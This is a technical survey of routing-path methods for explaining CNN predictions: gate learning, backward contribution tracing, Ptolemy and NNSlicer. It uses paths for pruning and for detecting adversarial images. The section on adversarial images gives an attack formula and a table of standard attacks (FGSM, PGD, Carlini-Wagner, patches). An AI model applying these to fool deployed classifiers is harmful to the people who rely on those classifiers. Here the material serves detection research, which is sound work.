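# Class-specific critical routing paths through convolutional networks

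## What a routing path is and what it is used for

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a sequence of layers to produce a score for each class it can recognise (cat, dog, car). Training on labelled images sets the weights in those layers, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. On any one image, much of the network contributes little or nothing to the winning score. A routing path is the set of channels, neurons or connections, usually a small fraction of the network, that a method selects as responsible for the prediction on that image. The idea took its present form in 2018. Researchers have since used paths to explain single predictions, to compare how a network processes different classes, to shrink a network for a single task and to detect images that an attacker has altered.

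### Channels, neurons and the on/off pattern

In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights called a filter slides across the layer's input. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the input values they cover and adds up the products. Each filter produces a map of numbers called a channel, with high values where the input matches the filter's pattern. A layer has as many channels as filters. VGG-16, a standard classifier used in many path experiments, has 13 convolutional layers with about 4,000 channels in total. A neuron is a single number, either at one position in a channel or from one unit of a fully connected layer, where every unit takes input from every unit of the previous layer. A connection multiplies one neuron's value by a weight and adds the result to the sum that forms a neuron in the next layer.

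The neuron then passes the sum through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A neuron that outputs zero for a given image is inactive and adds nothing to the next layer. Because the sums depend on the image, the set of inactive neurons does too. Even before training, around 50% of hidden outputs are zero when the weights are chosen uniformly at random, according to the survey *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024). Some papers call an inactive neuron "dead", which can be confused with the "dying ReLU" problem. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) uses that name for neurons that output zero for every input.

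The activation pattern records 1 for each active neuron and 0 for each inactive one across all the hidden layers (those between the image and the scores). *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) defines it as a vector of N zeros and ones for a network with N hidden neurons. As long as the pattern stays the same, each ReLU either always passes its input or always blocks it, so the whole network reduces to a linear formula plus a constant.

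This on/off behaviour gives the word "path" its most literal sense. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, wrote the output of a ReLU network as a sum over chains, where a chain runs from one input number to the output through exactly one neuron per layer:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{p} x_p \, A_p(x) \, v_p$$

Here x_p is the input number at which chain p starts, v_p is the product of the weights along it, and A_p(x) is 1 if every neuron on the chain is active and 0 otherwise. A single inactive neuron therefore makes A_p(x) zero for every chain that runs through it. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves a version for networks that also have constant terms.

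Two studies tested how much of a network's decision depends on its activation pattern, the zeros and ones that record which neurons are off or on. Lakshminarayanan and Singh froze the on/off states of a network and trained fresh weights around them. States from late in training gave test results as good as those of an ordinary ReLU network, while states from early in training did worse. *The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives broader evidence. It split each neuron's output into its sign and its size; in a ReLU network, the signs are the activation pattern. In large enough networks, a classifier that compared images only by the signs in the last hidden layer about matched the full model's accuracy. Flipping 20% of the signs in every hidden layer reduced accuracy to chance. The study also replaced every size with a random number while keeping the signs fixed. A residual network,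 which has shortcuts around its layers, then kept 93–95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but a plain feedforward ReLU network lost about 36 percentage points.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the flips spread through all later layers, whereas the other experiment restored the original signs at each layer. A flipped neuron in a ReLU network also takes a negative value, which never occurs in normal operation. A third experiment is more informative about routing paths. It used a training penalty to push the sign codes of same-class images apart, and test accuracy fell sharply while training accuracy stayed high. Images of one class therefore tend to share an on/off pattern in networks that generalise well, but path methods still have to show that a small part of that pattern accounts for the network's decision.

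### Three things that papers call a path

A toy network shows the differences. Its left column holds units A1, A2 and A3, its middle column holds B1, B2 and B3, and its right column holds the scores for cat, dog and car. Each unit connects to all three in the next column, which makes eighteen connections. On one image, A1 has the value 2, A2 is inactive, and A3 has the value 1. B1 receives 4 from A1 and 1 from A3, so its value is 5. B2 receives 1 from A1 and 3 from A3, so its value is 4. B3 receives −3 from A1 and 1 from A3, and ReLU turns the negative sum into zero. B1 and B2 both feed the cat score with weight 1, so cat scores 9, which is higher than dog or car.

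Some methods return a set of channels. In *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (2018), Wang, Su and colleagues attached a control gate to each channel. The gate is a non-negative number that multiplies the channel's output, and an optimiser learns it afresh for each image. They called a channel critical if setting it to zero would severely reduce performance. If each circle in the toy example stands for a channel, such a method might return A1, A3, B1 and B2, without using the lines between them to make the selection.

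Other methods select neurons and connections together. Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, traced the largest contributions backwards from the predicted class and called the result the effective path. Suppose we keep, for each unit, the fewest inputs that supply at least 70% of its value. For the cat score we keep both B1 and B2, because B1 alone supplies 5 of 9. For B1 we keep only A1, and for B2 only A3. The path contains the same four units as before, plus cat, but not the connections from A3 to B1 and from A1 to B2. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, also select a subnetwork, neuron by neuron, and describe it as a union of paths from input to output.

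A path can also be a single chain. The toy network has 27 chains, nine of which end at cat. Four of those nine are active on this image, contributing 4, 3, 1 and 1 to the score, and the strongest runs from A1 through B1 to cat. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use chains of this kind in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*. In convolutional layers, they treat each channel's average value as a neuron. The number of chains is the product of the layer widths, so five layers of 100 channels give ten billion chains. Zhao and colleagues search among the chains by random mutation. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. They look for one neuron per layer and report that images of the same category share influential chains.

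| Meaning of "path" | What it contains in the toy example | Part of the cat score that runs through it |
|---|---|---|
| Set of channels | A1, A3, B1, B2 | 9 of 9 |
| Set of neurons and connections | A1→B1, A3→B2, B1→cat, B2→cat, with their end points | 7 of 9 |
| Chain | A1→B1→cat | 4 of 9 |

Density, the fraction that a path keeps, also depends on what one counts. The channel path keeps four of six channels (67%), while the connection path keeps four of eighteen connections (22%), although both pass through the same hidden units. Densities from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

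### The analogy with program execution

Several of these methods took their idea from software engineering. A compiler divides a program into basic blocks, stretches of code without a branch, and links them in a control-flow graph. An execution path is the sequence of blocks that one run passes through. Recordings of such paths, summarised in *Programs Follow Paths* (Ball and Larus, 1999), showed that most programs in a standard benchmark collection executed 90% of their instructions along only 10 to 100 paths. The two most complex programs needed about 1,000, although every program had more than four billion potential paths. The heavily used paths are called hot paths.

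Paths also help to find errors. Ball and Larus give an example from earlier work on the year-2000 problem, in which a program stores years as two digits and calculates age by subtracting the birth year from the current year. When the current year is 98, the program never takes both the "under 15" branch and the "finished college" branch in one path. When the year is 01, ages become negative and some paths include both branches. Comparing the paths from the two runs exposes the fault even if nobody has guessed its cause. For some later dates, both runs would execute the same blocks and only the combinations would differ. Paths are recorded to catch such differences, which a list of blocks would miss.

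Qiu and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks by treating the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weighted connections as edges. Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020) likened heavily used neurons to hot paths in *Ptolemy*, a hardware and software system for detecting attacks. In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) built a counterpart of the control-flow graph to measure how thoroughly a set of test images exercises a network.

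The analogy with a program's execution path is imperfect because a program runs only the blocks on its path, while a convolutional network ordinarily computes every layer in full for every image. The closest equivalent to a recorded execution is the activation pattern, which can be read exactly. A routing path is selected by estimated importance, so it depends on the estimate and the cut-off. Software engineers had already had problems with neuron coverage, a more direct borrowing from software testing that counts how many neurons a test set activates. Xie and colleagues cite findings that a handful of inputs can reach 100% coverage and that coverage has no strong or positive correlation with finding defects. They attribute these problems to the opacity of a network's logic, since a programmer knows what a branch is for but nobody has comparable knowledge of a neuron.

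### From the path of one image to a verdict

Gan and colleagues give the clearest account of the procedure. Before the network is put into use, they extract the path of every training image that it classifies correctly. Each path is a string of bits, with a 1 for each selected neuron. A bitwise OR over the paths of all the images in a class gives the class path, which includes every neuron selected for at least one of those images. When a new image arrives, the network predicts its class, and the same method extracts its path. They compare this path with the class path of the predicted class to get a similarity score, which a small classifier uses to accept or reject the prediction. Wang and colleagues did not combine paths by class, but trained a classifier directly on the gate values of normal and altered images.

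The usual measure for comparing two sets, such as the paths of two classes, is the Jaccard coefficient, which is the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. It works poorly for comparing an image with a class because class paths are much larger than image paths. An image path of 4 connections that lies wholly inside a class path of 10 has a Jaccard coefficient of only 0.4. Qiu and colleagues therefore define image-class similarity as the size of the intersection divided by the size of the image's path, which gives 1 in this example.

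The comparison is most often used for detection, but a class path can also guide cutting a network down to recognise only that class. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports such single-class networks with 90% fewer neurons in the higher layers. On average, they recognised 98.6% of the images of their class and wrongly accepted 11.0% of other images.

### Adversarial images and how to score a detector

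An adversarial image is an image that someone has altered, usually imperceptibly, so that the network misclassifies it. In a targeted attack the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance; in an untargeted attack any wrong class will do. Wang and colleagues generated both kinds with nearly the same formula. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from a given label. The targeted attack repeats the step

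$$x_t = \text{clip}\big(x_{t-1} - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_{t-1}), y^*))\big)$$

which shifts each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that lowers the loss for the target class y\*, and clips the result to valid pixel values. The untargeted version replaces y\* with the true class and the minus sign with a plus, so that the image moves away from its correct label. Wang and colleagues took ten steps with ε = 0.01.

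The names of a few standard attacks recur throughout the literature on paths:

| Attack | How it alters the image |
|---|---|
| FGSM (fast gradient sign method) | A single step of the kind above |
| BIM (basic iterative method) | The same step, smaller and repeated |
| PGD (projected gradient descent) | Repeated steps, usually from a random start, with a return to the permitted distance from the original after each |
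| JSMA (Jacobian-based saliency map attack) | Changes to the few pixels with most influence on the scores |
| DeepFool | A search for the smallest change that crosses the nearest boundary between classes |
| Carlini-Wagner | An optimisation that trades the size of the change against success in altering the prediction |
| Adversarial patch | A visible patch that works on many images and in many positions |

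A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the network. An adaptive attacker also knows the detector and builds the attack to evade it, which is a much harder test. Zhao and colleagues add three other kinds of abnormal input: images unlike the network's training data, random noise, and meaningless images that the network still classifies with confidence.

Experimenters usually score a detector by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it rates a random abnormal input as more suspicious than a random normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two normal images have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to their class paths, two adversarial images have 0.85 and 0.3, and lower similarity counts as more suspicious. The detector orders three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. The AUC doesn't determine where to set the alarm threshold, and a detector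 with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare.

Whether paths can support these uses depends on several properties that no definition of a path guarantees. If the paths of different classes overlap heavily, a class path describes the network as a whole more than it describes the class. A path may also be unfaithful, reproducing the prediction without containing the evidence that the network used. Khakzar and colleagues found in 2021 that methods which prune a network to the smallest part with the same output can select neurons that were inactive on the original image. Paths may also be unstable, changing with the cut-off, a slight shift of the image or a second training run. Use in detection further depends on whether comparing paths still exposes an attack by someone who knew that paths would be compared.

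## Finding a path by learning a gate for each channel

To find out which channels a prediction needs, one can turn channels down and check whether the prediction stays the same. VGG-16 has 4,224 channels, far too many to try every combination. In 2018 Wang and colleagues turned the search into an optimisation, which they called Distillation Guided Routing. Distillation ordinarily means training a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Here the small network is the large one with some channels turned down or off. The optimiser adjusts only the control gate on each channel and leaves the trained weights unchanged.

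### The loss

Let p₁ to pₘ be the network's original probabilities for its m classes on one image, and q₁ to qₘ the probabilities once every gate λ multiplies its channel. The method minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log q_i \;+\; \gamma \sum_{c} \lambda_c, \qquad \lambda_c \ge 0$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the gated network gives the same probabilities as the original. The second term penalizes every open gate. Because the target is the network's own output, the method needs no label and finds a path whether the prediction is right or wrong.

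Wang and colleagues ruled out negative gates because these would reverse the sign of a channel's output and drastically change the values that later layers receive. A gate can exceed 1, however, so the remaining channels can make up for some of the signal lost from the others. Using one gate per channel also keeps the result compact, whereas the earlier Feedback network learns a gate for every neuron and needs about 13 million for VGG-16.

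### Thirty steps from fully open gates

For each image, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the network, record its probabilities and top class, and set every gate to 1.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient with respect to each gate, with γ = 0.05.
3. Move the gates by gradient descent with learning rate 0.1 and momentum 0.9, which adds nine-tenths of the previous movement to each new one. Clip the results to the range 0 to 10.
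4. Run the gated network. If its top class is still the original one and the loss is the lowest so far, save the gates.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until 30 updates are complete, and return the last gates saved. If no update kept the top class, reset every gate to 1, which makes the whole network the path.

The first update lowers every gate from 1 to 0.995. At that point q equals p, so the cross-entropy is at its minimum, its gradient is zero, and only the penalty changes the gates. Across thirteen layers, these small reductions shrink the class scores by about 6% (ignoring the network's constant terms), which makes the prediction less confident. From the second update on, the cross-entropy pushes up the gates of channels that support the winning class, and these gates begin to separate from the rest.

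Now take a channel that the prediction ignores, such as the inactive unit A2 in the toy network. Changing its gate changes nothing downstream, so the gate feels only the constant pull of the penalty, 0.05. With momentum, the gate's value after n updates is

$$\lambda_n = 1 - 0.05\,\big[\,n - 9\,(1 - 0.9^{n})\,\big]$$

| Updates | Value of an ignored gate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.793 |
| 20 | 0.395 |
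| 28 | 0.026 |
| 29 | 0 (−0.021 before clipping) |

The gate closes at update 29 of 30. If the run had stopped at update 28, every ignored channel would still have a small positive gate. Wang and colleagues' illustration puts any channel with a gate above zero on the path, so all of these channels would count as critical. Halving γ would leave ignored gates at 0.47 after all 30 updates, while doubling it would close them at update 18. A cut-off slightly above zero would remove the sudden change at update 29, but the size of the path would still depend on the number of updates and the strength of the penalty. Khakzar and colleagues found that the gates' starting value also matters.

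The loss alone does not determine the path. Closing every gate would remove the penalty and leave an output that ignores the image. If that output gave all 1,000 ImageNet classes the same probability, the loss would be ln 1000, or about 6.9, which equals the penalty on 138 fully open gates. The VGG-16 paths keep about 570 channels, so unless their gates average less than about 0.24, the loss would be lower with every gate closed. The path therefore exists partly because of the rule about keeping the top class and the limit of 30 updates. It is better understood as a point where the optimiser stopped than as the smallest set of channels that could keep the top class.

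### Density and accuracy

Wang and colleagues ran the method on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They compared it with two greedy baselines, one ranking by the size of the weights and the other by the size of the channels' activations. Each baseline removes the lowest-ranked 2%, re-ranks the rest, and repeats until the top prediction changes.

| Network | Density with learned gates | Density, weight baseline | Density, activation baseline | Top-5 accuracy, full network | Top-5 accuracy, learned gates |
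|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 13.51% | 89.23% | 88.77% | 89.99% | 88.54% |
| AlexNet | 22.43% | 93.20% | 88.13% | 78.65% | 77.21% |
| ResNet-50 | 12.02% | not run | 72.32% | 92.58% | 89.14% |

The table omits top-1 accuracy because it cannot change. The procedure saves only gates that preserve the top class and otherwise restores the full network, so VGG-16 scores 70.79% with or without gates. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the five highest scores, can change. It fell by 1.45 points on VGG-16, compared with 4.57 and 5.14 points for the baselines. This is still a mild test, since the loss penalizes any difference between the gated network's probabilities and the original ones.

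The fallback to the whole network must have been rare. The VGG-16 densities have a spread of 4.19 points around their mean. If this is the standard deviation across images, fewer than one image in 400 could have had a density of 100%, because more would have made the spread larger.

The gap between 13.5% and 89% is large, but the baselines were at a disadvantage that has little to do with how well they choose channels. They stop at the first change of prediction, which on VGG-16 came after only five or six rounds, while the gate optimiser can pass through a wrong prediction and recover. It can also amplify the channels it keeps, which the baselines cannot. A fairer comparison would let every ranking rescale the channels it keeps and continue past the first error.

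### Removing the critical channels

A better test of the gates is to remove the channels they mark as critical from the original network and leave everything else unchanged, because the optimisation does not guarantee the outcome. For each image separately, Wang and colleagues set to zero the 1% of critical channels with the largest gates. Top-1 accuracy fell by 33.84 points and top-5 accuracy by 26.92. On VGG-16, that 1% is 0.13% of all channels, which is five or six out of 4,224. When the whole path was removed, accuracy was close to zero.

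So a large gate does mark a channel that matters to the prediction. But the experiment has no control to show whether it marks such channels better than a method that needs less computation. The experiment would need to remove equally many random channels from the same layers, because the first layers of VGG-16 have only 64 channels each and losing a few there could upset any prediction. It would also need to remove equally many channels with high activations, which can be found in a single pass through the network. If that did the same damage, the thirty updates would have added nothing to the ranking. A control matters even more when whole paths are removed, since deleting 570 random channels might also ruin the network. Wang and colleagues did repeat the experiment starting from the smallest gates, but this compares critical channels only with one another, not with channels off the path.

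Recent studies of other architectures include such controls. *Artificial Unintelligence* (2026), a study of language models, compares each selected set of neurons with twenty random sets matched in size and activation strength. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) learned which of 74,160 nodes in a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as patches) are enough to decide whether an image belongs to one class. On test images, half of them from that class, the selected sets of nodes agreed with the full network 89.4–90.2% of the time. Random sets of the same size agreed at most 67.9% of the time.

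Zhang also tested whether the selected nodes are the ones a class depends on. The test first deleted 70% of the network's weights, which harmed some classes much more than others, and then restored some of them. Restoring weights among the nodes selected for a class undid most of the total damage, far more than restoring the same number among random nodes or nodes selected for other classes. This is good evidence that learned masks can find nodes a class depends on. But the test concerned whole classes in a transformer, so the result can't be extended to the per-image gates of VGG-16 without a similar test.

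There is another reason to want the control on convolutional networks. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, reconstructed images from single deep channels and found that channels that count for a class and channels that count against it both retained much of the whole scene, including foreground and background. Only their signed sum concentrated on the object. A channel may therefore contribute by cancelling the background, which ranking channels one at a time by activation would miss. Learning all the gates together could in principle detect this. However, the loss of Wang and colleagues may instead encourage closing channels that count against the class, since that is an easy way to raise the winning score again once it has dropped.

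### One set of gates for a whole class

Wang, Hu and Su (2019), in *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork*, learned one set of gates for each class instead of one for each image. They replaced the comparison of all the probabilities with a yes-or-no version, where the gated network must match the full network's score for that one class. They kept γ at 0.05, ran five rounds with Adam (an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter), and took the gates with the lowest loss among those with a density below 50%. Each training round used 1,000 images of the class and 1,000 of other classes. The images of other classes are essential because, without them, gates that made the network give the same answer to every image could look successful.

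The group followed this with *Interpret Neural Networks by Extracting Critical Subnetworks* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2020), which covers sets of channels for both single images and classes. Two other papers from 2020 changed what the optimiser learns. In *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling*, Li, Ji and colleagues added a controlling module to each layer to encode the path, and used the result to interpret the network and speed it up. *Architecture Disentanglement for Deep Neural Networks* learned its subnetworks with an objective that limits the information passing between successive layers.

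### From adjustable gates to switches

Much of the newer work uses gates that are either open or closed. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) applies them to small convolutional networks. Each gate is controlled by an adjustable number that starts at 2, and the channel passes unchanged as long as this number is above zero. The remaining channels can therefore no longer be amplified to compensate for missing ones. An on/off gate has no useful gradient, so the optimiser uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve to update the number. The optimisation takes 300 steps, ten times as many as in 2018.

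The study also shows how easily such a search can succeed. Its networks came from ten clients that trained on very uneven mixtures of classes and repeatedly averaged their weights. One network, with 448 gated channels, recognised 43% of CIFAR-10 test images but no cats or deer. Yet for every class the optimiser found 24 to 47 channels that alone recognised at least 99.9% of that class's images. The study concludes that working subnetworks survive inside a model that fails to use them. But the score counts only images of the target class, so a subnetwork that answered "cat" to every picture would also get 100%. Removing the channels reduced accuracy to nearly zero for nine classes, but for cats and deer it was already zero. A new linear classifier trained on the network's last features reached 64.7%, which shows that information about the classes was present, but not that the selected channels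 carried it.

Zhang avoids this problem by training the mask to reproduce the network's own decisions, including its mistakes, on images from inside and outside the class. Switches don't fully prevent compensation in a transformer, because its normalisation layers amplify the signal that remains after other nodes are removed, so Zhang limits that amplification.

In convolutional networks, a gate of zero may not silence a channel if batch normalisation comes next. This step shifts and rescales each channel, so it can turn the zero into some other constant. *Beyond Global Divergences* (2026) placed its gates just before batch normalisation when it trained them on a frozen ResNet-50. The study also found that gates with a purely continuous distribution clustered near 1, leaving very little probability near zero. Wang and colleagues avoided the normalisation problem in ResNet-50 by gating the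 outputs of whole blocks, and they got exact zeros by clipping.

Gate learning has a measurable advantage over simple ranking, at least in language models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that learned masks found much smaller sets of nodes than a ranking by estimated contribution at every required level of performance. This took 32 rounds of tuning the optimiser's settings, with eight runs per round, and the first rounds generally gave poor results. A path's size therefore still depends partly on how much effort went into finding it. *EXP-CAM* (2025) learns a mask over the image rather than gates on channels, then keeps the channels with the strongest activations in each block, which is close to the ranking used as a baseline in 2018.

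*Certified Circuits* (2026) measured performance at many sizes, rather than letting the optimiser fix the size, for class-specific sets of neurons on five image datasets. Very small sets missed neurons that the class needed, and recognition of the class peaked at an intermediate size. Larger sets added competing or misleading features, which made recognition worse. A single density such as 13.5% does not show where on this curve a path lies.

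## Finding a path by tracing contributions backwards

Each neuron computes a sum of products, so a single forward pass gives the amount that each input added to each neuron. Tracing methods use these products directly instead of learning gates, and most work backwards from the score of the predicted class. They don't use an optimiser, so the path doesn't depend on the number of updates. It still depends on a threshold and on how a contribution is defined, and tracing methods differ mainly in that definition.

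### The effective path

Qiu and colleagues designed the effective path partly because learning gates anew for every image was too slow for practical use. Suppose a neuron on the path has the value n, and its inputs have values aᵢ and weights wᵢ. The method keeps the smallest set S of inputs for which

$$\sum_{i \in S} w_i a_i \;\ge\; \theta\, n$$

where θ, the coverage threshold, lies between 0 and 1. The full procedure has four steps:

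1. Run the network and put the neuron of the predicted class on the path.
2. Multiply each of its inputs by the connecting weight and sort the products from largest to smallest.
3. Add up the products from the top, and stop once the total reaches θ times the neuron's value. The inputs counted so far join the path, along with their connections.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every neuron that has joined, one layer at a time, back to the first layer.

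Take a class score of 10 that comes from four neurons:

| Neuron | Value | Weight | Product | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 4 | 1.25 | 5 | 5 |
| H2 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 8 |
| H3 | 6 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| H4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |

With θ = 0.7 the target is 7, so H1 and H2 join the path. With θ = 0.5, H1 alone is enough, and with θ = 0.9, H3 joins as well. H3 is the most active of the four neurons, but it ranks third by contribution because its weight is small.

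The trace now has to explain H1 and H2. Suppose H1 sits at one position in a convolutional channel. Its inputs are then the patch of the previous layer that the filter covered at that position, called its receptive field, and the trace ranks only the products inside that patch. For a 3×3 filter and a single input channel, the inputs, weights and products might be

$$\begin{bmatrix}2&0&1\\1&3&0\\0&2&1\end{bmatrix}\quad \begin{bmatrix}0.5&1&0\\0.6&0.5&2\\1&0.25&0.4\end{bmatrix}\quad \begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\0.6&1.5&0\\0&0.5&0.4\end{bmatrix}$$

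The products add up to 4, the value of H1, so the target is 2.8. The centre supplies 1.5, the top left 1 and the middle left 0.6, which makes 3.1. Those three inputs join the path, and the other six are left out. H2 is traced separately through its own patch.

A real patch spans all the channels of the previous layer. In the deepest layers of VGG-16, a 3×3 filter covers 512 channels, so tracing a single neuron requires sorting 4,608 products. Patches of neighbouring neurons overlap, and an input selected by several neurons appears on the path only once. The path tends to widen on its way back to the image but remains a small part of the network. Gan and colleagues, who use the same rule in the most accurate version of Ptolemy, found that the path generally contains under 5% of neurons even at θ = 0.9.

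### When inputs cancel

All the products so far were zero or positive, but trained networks also have negative weights, through which one neuron inhibits another. For example, a neuron with the value 2 might have inputs that contribute +8, +3, +1, −4 and −6. At θ = 0.7 the target is 1.4. The +8 input alone exceeds that, so the trace keeps only that input and stops.

Here, every θ above 0 and up to 1 selects the same input. The selection leaves out the +3, even though it is larger than the neuron's value. It also leaves out the two inhibitory inputs, without which the neuron's value would be 12.

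Negative products can never be selected. The positive products always add up to at least the neuron's value (leaving aside the constant that many neurons add), so the running total reaches the target before the sorting gets to a negative product. An inactive neuron can't be selected either, because its product is zero. The effective path therefore avoids the fault that Khakzar and colleagues found in some pruning methods. But excluding negative products also means that a path can miss a change that matters. If an attacker altered the image so that the input contributing −6 became inactive, the neuron's value would rise from 2 to 8. The target would rise to 5.6, but the +8 would still exceed it, so the selection at this neuron wouldn't change.

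The trace has a similar gap at the top of the network. It starts only from the winning class's score, so it misses any neuron that helps "cat" win solely by lowering the "dog" score.

### Ptolemy's shortcuts

Backward tracing can't start until the network has made its prediction. It also needs the individual products, which a chip normally adds up and discards. Gan and colleagues put the extra memory for storing them all at 9 to 420 times the normal amount. The extra arithmetic is much smaller, up to 30% on AlexNet at θ = 0.9, because the trace sorts products only for neurons already on the path. But sorting and computing running totals are hard to do in parallel. In ordinary software, detection with this method took 15.4 times as long as running AlexNet and 50.7 times as long as running ResNet-50.

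Ptolemy therefore offers ways to extract a path with less overhead. One is to work forwards, ranking each layer's neurons by their own values as soon as the layer finishes and keeping the largest while the next layer runs. In the table above, a forward rule that kept two neurons would take H3 and H1 and leave out H2, although H2 adds twice as much to the class score as H3. Forward extraction does not use the predicted class to select neurons, and its result is closer to the activation ranking that Wang and colleagues used as a baseline in 2018 than to a trace of contributions.

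Another shortcut replaces the cumulative threshold θ with an absolute one, φ. The chip compares each product with φ as soon as the product is computed and stores the result as a single bit, so it doesn't need to sort the products. With φ = 2.5, a backward trace of the class score would still select H1 and H2. In the cancelling example, it would select both +8 and +3, because an absolute threshold doesn't stop when a running total reaches a target. It would still miss the inhibitory inputs.

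The remaining option is to extract the path from only the last few layers. A programmer can also choose the type of threshold separately for each layer. Gan and colleagues found a way to save memory with cumulative thresholds. The trace uses fewer than 5% of the products, so the system can recompute those instead of storing them all.

To measure the time and energy needed for path extraction, they designed and simulated a chip with extra circuits for it, which added 5.2% to the chip's area. The table gives both measurements as multiples of those for an ordinary run of the network.

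| Variant | Time, AlexNet | Energy, AlexNet | Time, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward, cumulative | 12.3× | 7.7× | 195.4× |
| Backward, absolute in the first half of the network and cumulative in the second | 1.7× | 1.4× | 47.3× |
| Backward, absolute | 1.2× | 1.1× | 3.2× |
| Forward, absolute | 1.02× | 1.16× | 2.1× |

Ptolemy's headline overhead of 2%, shown in the bottom row, is for an eight-layer network on a purpose-built chip, using the variant that was least accurate at detecting attacks. On ResNet-18, the same variant doubles the running time. Deeper networks have more overhead because each extra layer adds neurons to trace, and ResNet-18 also keeps a larger share of its neurons.

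Stopping early may be the best of the shortcuts. Limiting the backward, cumulative trace to the last three layers of AlexNet cut the time from 12.3 to 1.1 times that of an ordinary run, with almost no loss of detection accuracy. That is slightly faster than tracing the whole network with absolute thresholds, and it keeps the more careful definition of a contribution. Starting a forward extraction later saved no time, since the extraction already overlaps with the network's computation, but it reduced energy use by 8.4%. Lowering θ also speeds up full traces, which took 4.7 times as long as an ordinary run on AlexNet at θ = 0.1 and 25.7 times as long at θ = 0.9.

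Ptolemy-DL, the project's public code, doesn't support PyTorch. To repeat these experiments on a current PyTorch network, users have to convert the model to the project's own graph format and define any operations that the format lacks.

### Measuring against the average image

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*, made two objections to the effective path. It leaves out neurons with negative contributions, and it includes neurons that produce a large value for any image whatever. Their own method, NNSlicer, takes its name from program slicing, a debugging technique that finds the statements which affected a chosen variable. It works in three phases:

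1. Run all the training images and record the average value of each neuron. For a convolutional filter, this value is itself an average over all the positions where the filter was applied.
2. Run the image of interest and subtract the average from each neuron's value. The difference, Δ, shows how unusual the neuron's reaction is.
3. Work backwards from the chosen output, giving each neuron and connection a positive or negative tally.

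If neuron n has the tally Cₙ and differs from its average by Δy, the contribution of its input i is

$$c_i = C_n \cdot \Delta y \cdot w_i\, \Delta x_i$$

NNSlicer drops the smallest contributions to a neuron as long as their combined influence on it stays below a threshold. For each remaining contribution, it adds only the sign, +1 or −1, to the input's tally, because the sizes aren't comparable between different kinds of layer. Both NNSlicer and the effective path call their threshold θ, but a higher θ makes the selection smaller in NNSlicer and larger in the effective path.

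The cancelling neuron shows how much this changes. Suppose its own tally is positive and its inputs usually contribute the amounts in the third column:

| Input | Product on this image | Average product | Difference | Added to tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | +8 | 0 | nothing |
| 2 | +3 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | 0 | nothing |
| 4 | −4 | −4 | 0 | nothing |
| 5 | −6 | −2 | −4 | +1 |
| Sum | 2 | 4 | −2 | |

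The effective path keeps only input 1. NNSlicer drops input 1 because it contributes +8 on every image, and keeps inputs 2 and 5. Input 5 is inhibitory but gets a positive mark because it helped push the neuron below its average on this image. A positive tally therefore doesn't mean a neuron raised the class score.

A path meant to reproduce the prediction should include input 1, because the prediction may well collapse without it. Input 1 can be left out if the path is meant to show what was particular about this image.

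Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods by pruning networks to handle only some of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. When they removed 55% of the weights according to NNSlicer's tallies for the remaining classes, accuracy stayed around 80% without retraining. Accuracy was much lower when they used the effective path to select weights. This supports the broader definition of a contribution, but the methods differ in several ways, so the gain could come from the negative contributions, the comparison with the average, or having a tally to rank weights by.

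### Relevance propagation and test suites

Xie and colleagues also trace backwards for Neuron Path Coverage, but they distribute the whole class score before selecting anything. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, an existing method for explaining predictions. It sets the predicted class's relevance to its score and passes this amount back layer by layer, so that the relevances in each layer add up to the score. In the simplest version, a neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their products, so H1 to H4 would get 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5.

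The method selects neurons only after this step. In each layer, it takes the neurons with the highest positive relevance until their sum exceeds a share α of the class score. With α = 0.7, this gives H1 and H2, as before. The results can differ one layer further back, because H3 and H4 still pass on their relevance even though they are not on the path. A neuron that mainly feeds H3 can therefore be selected. The path is a list of important neurons for each layer, and these neurons need not form connected routes.

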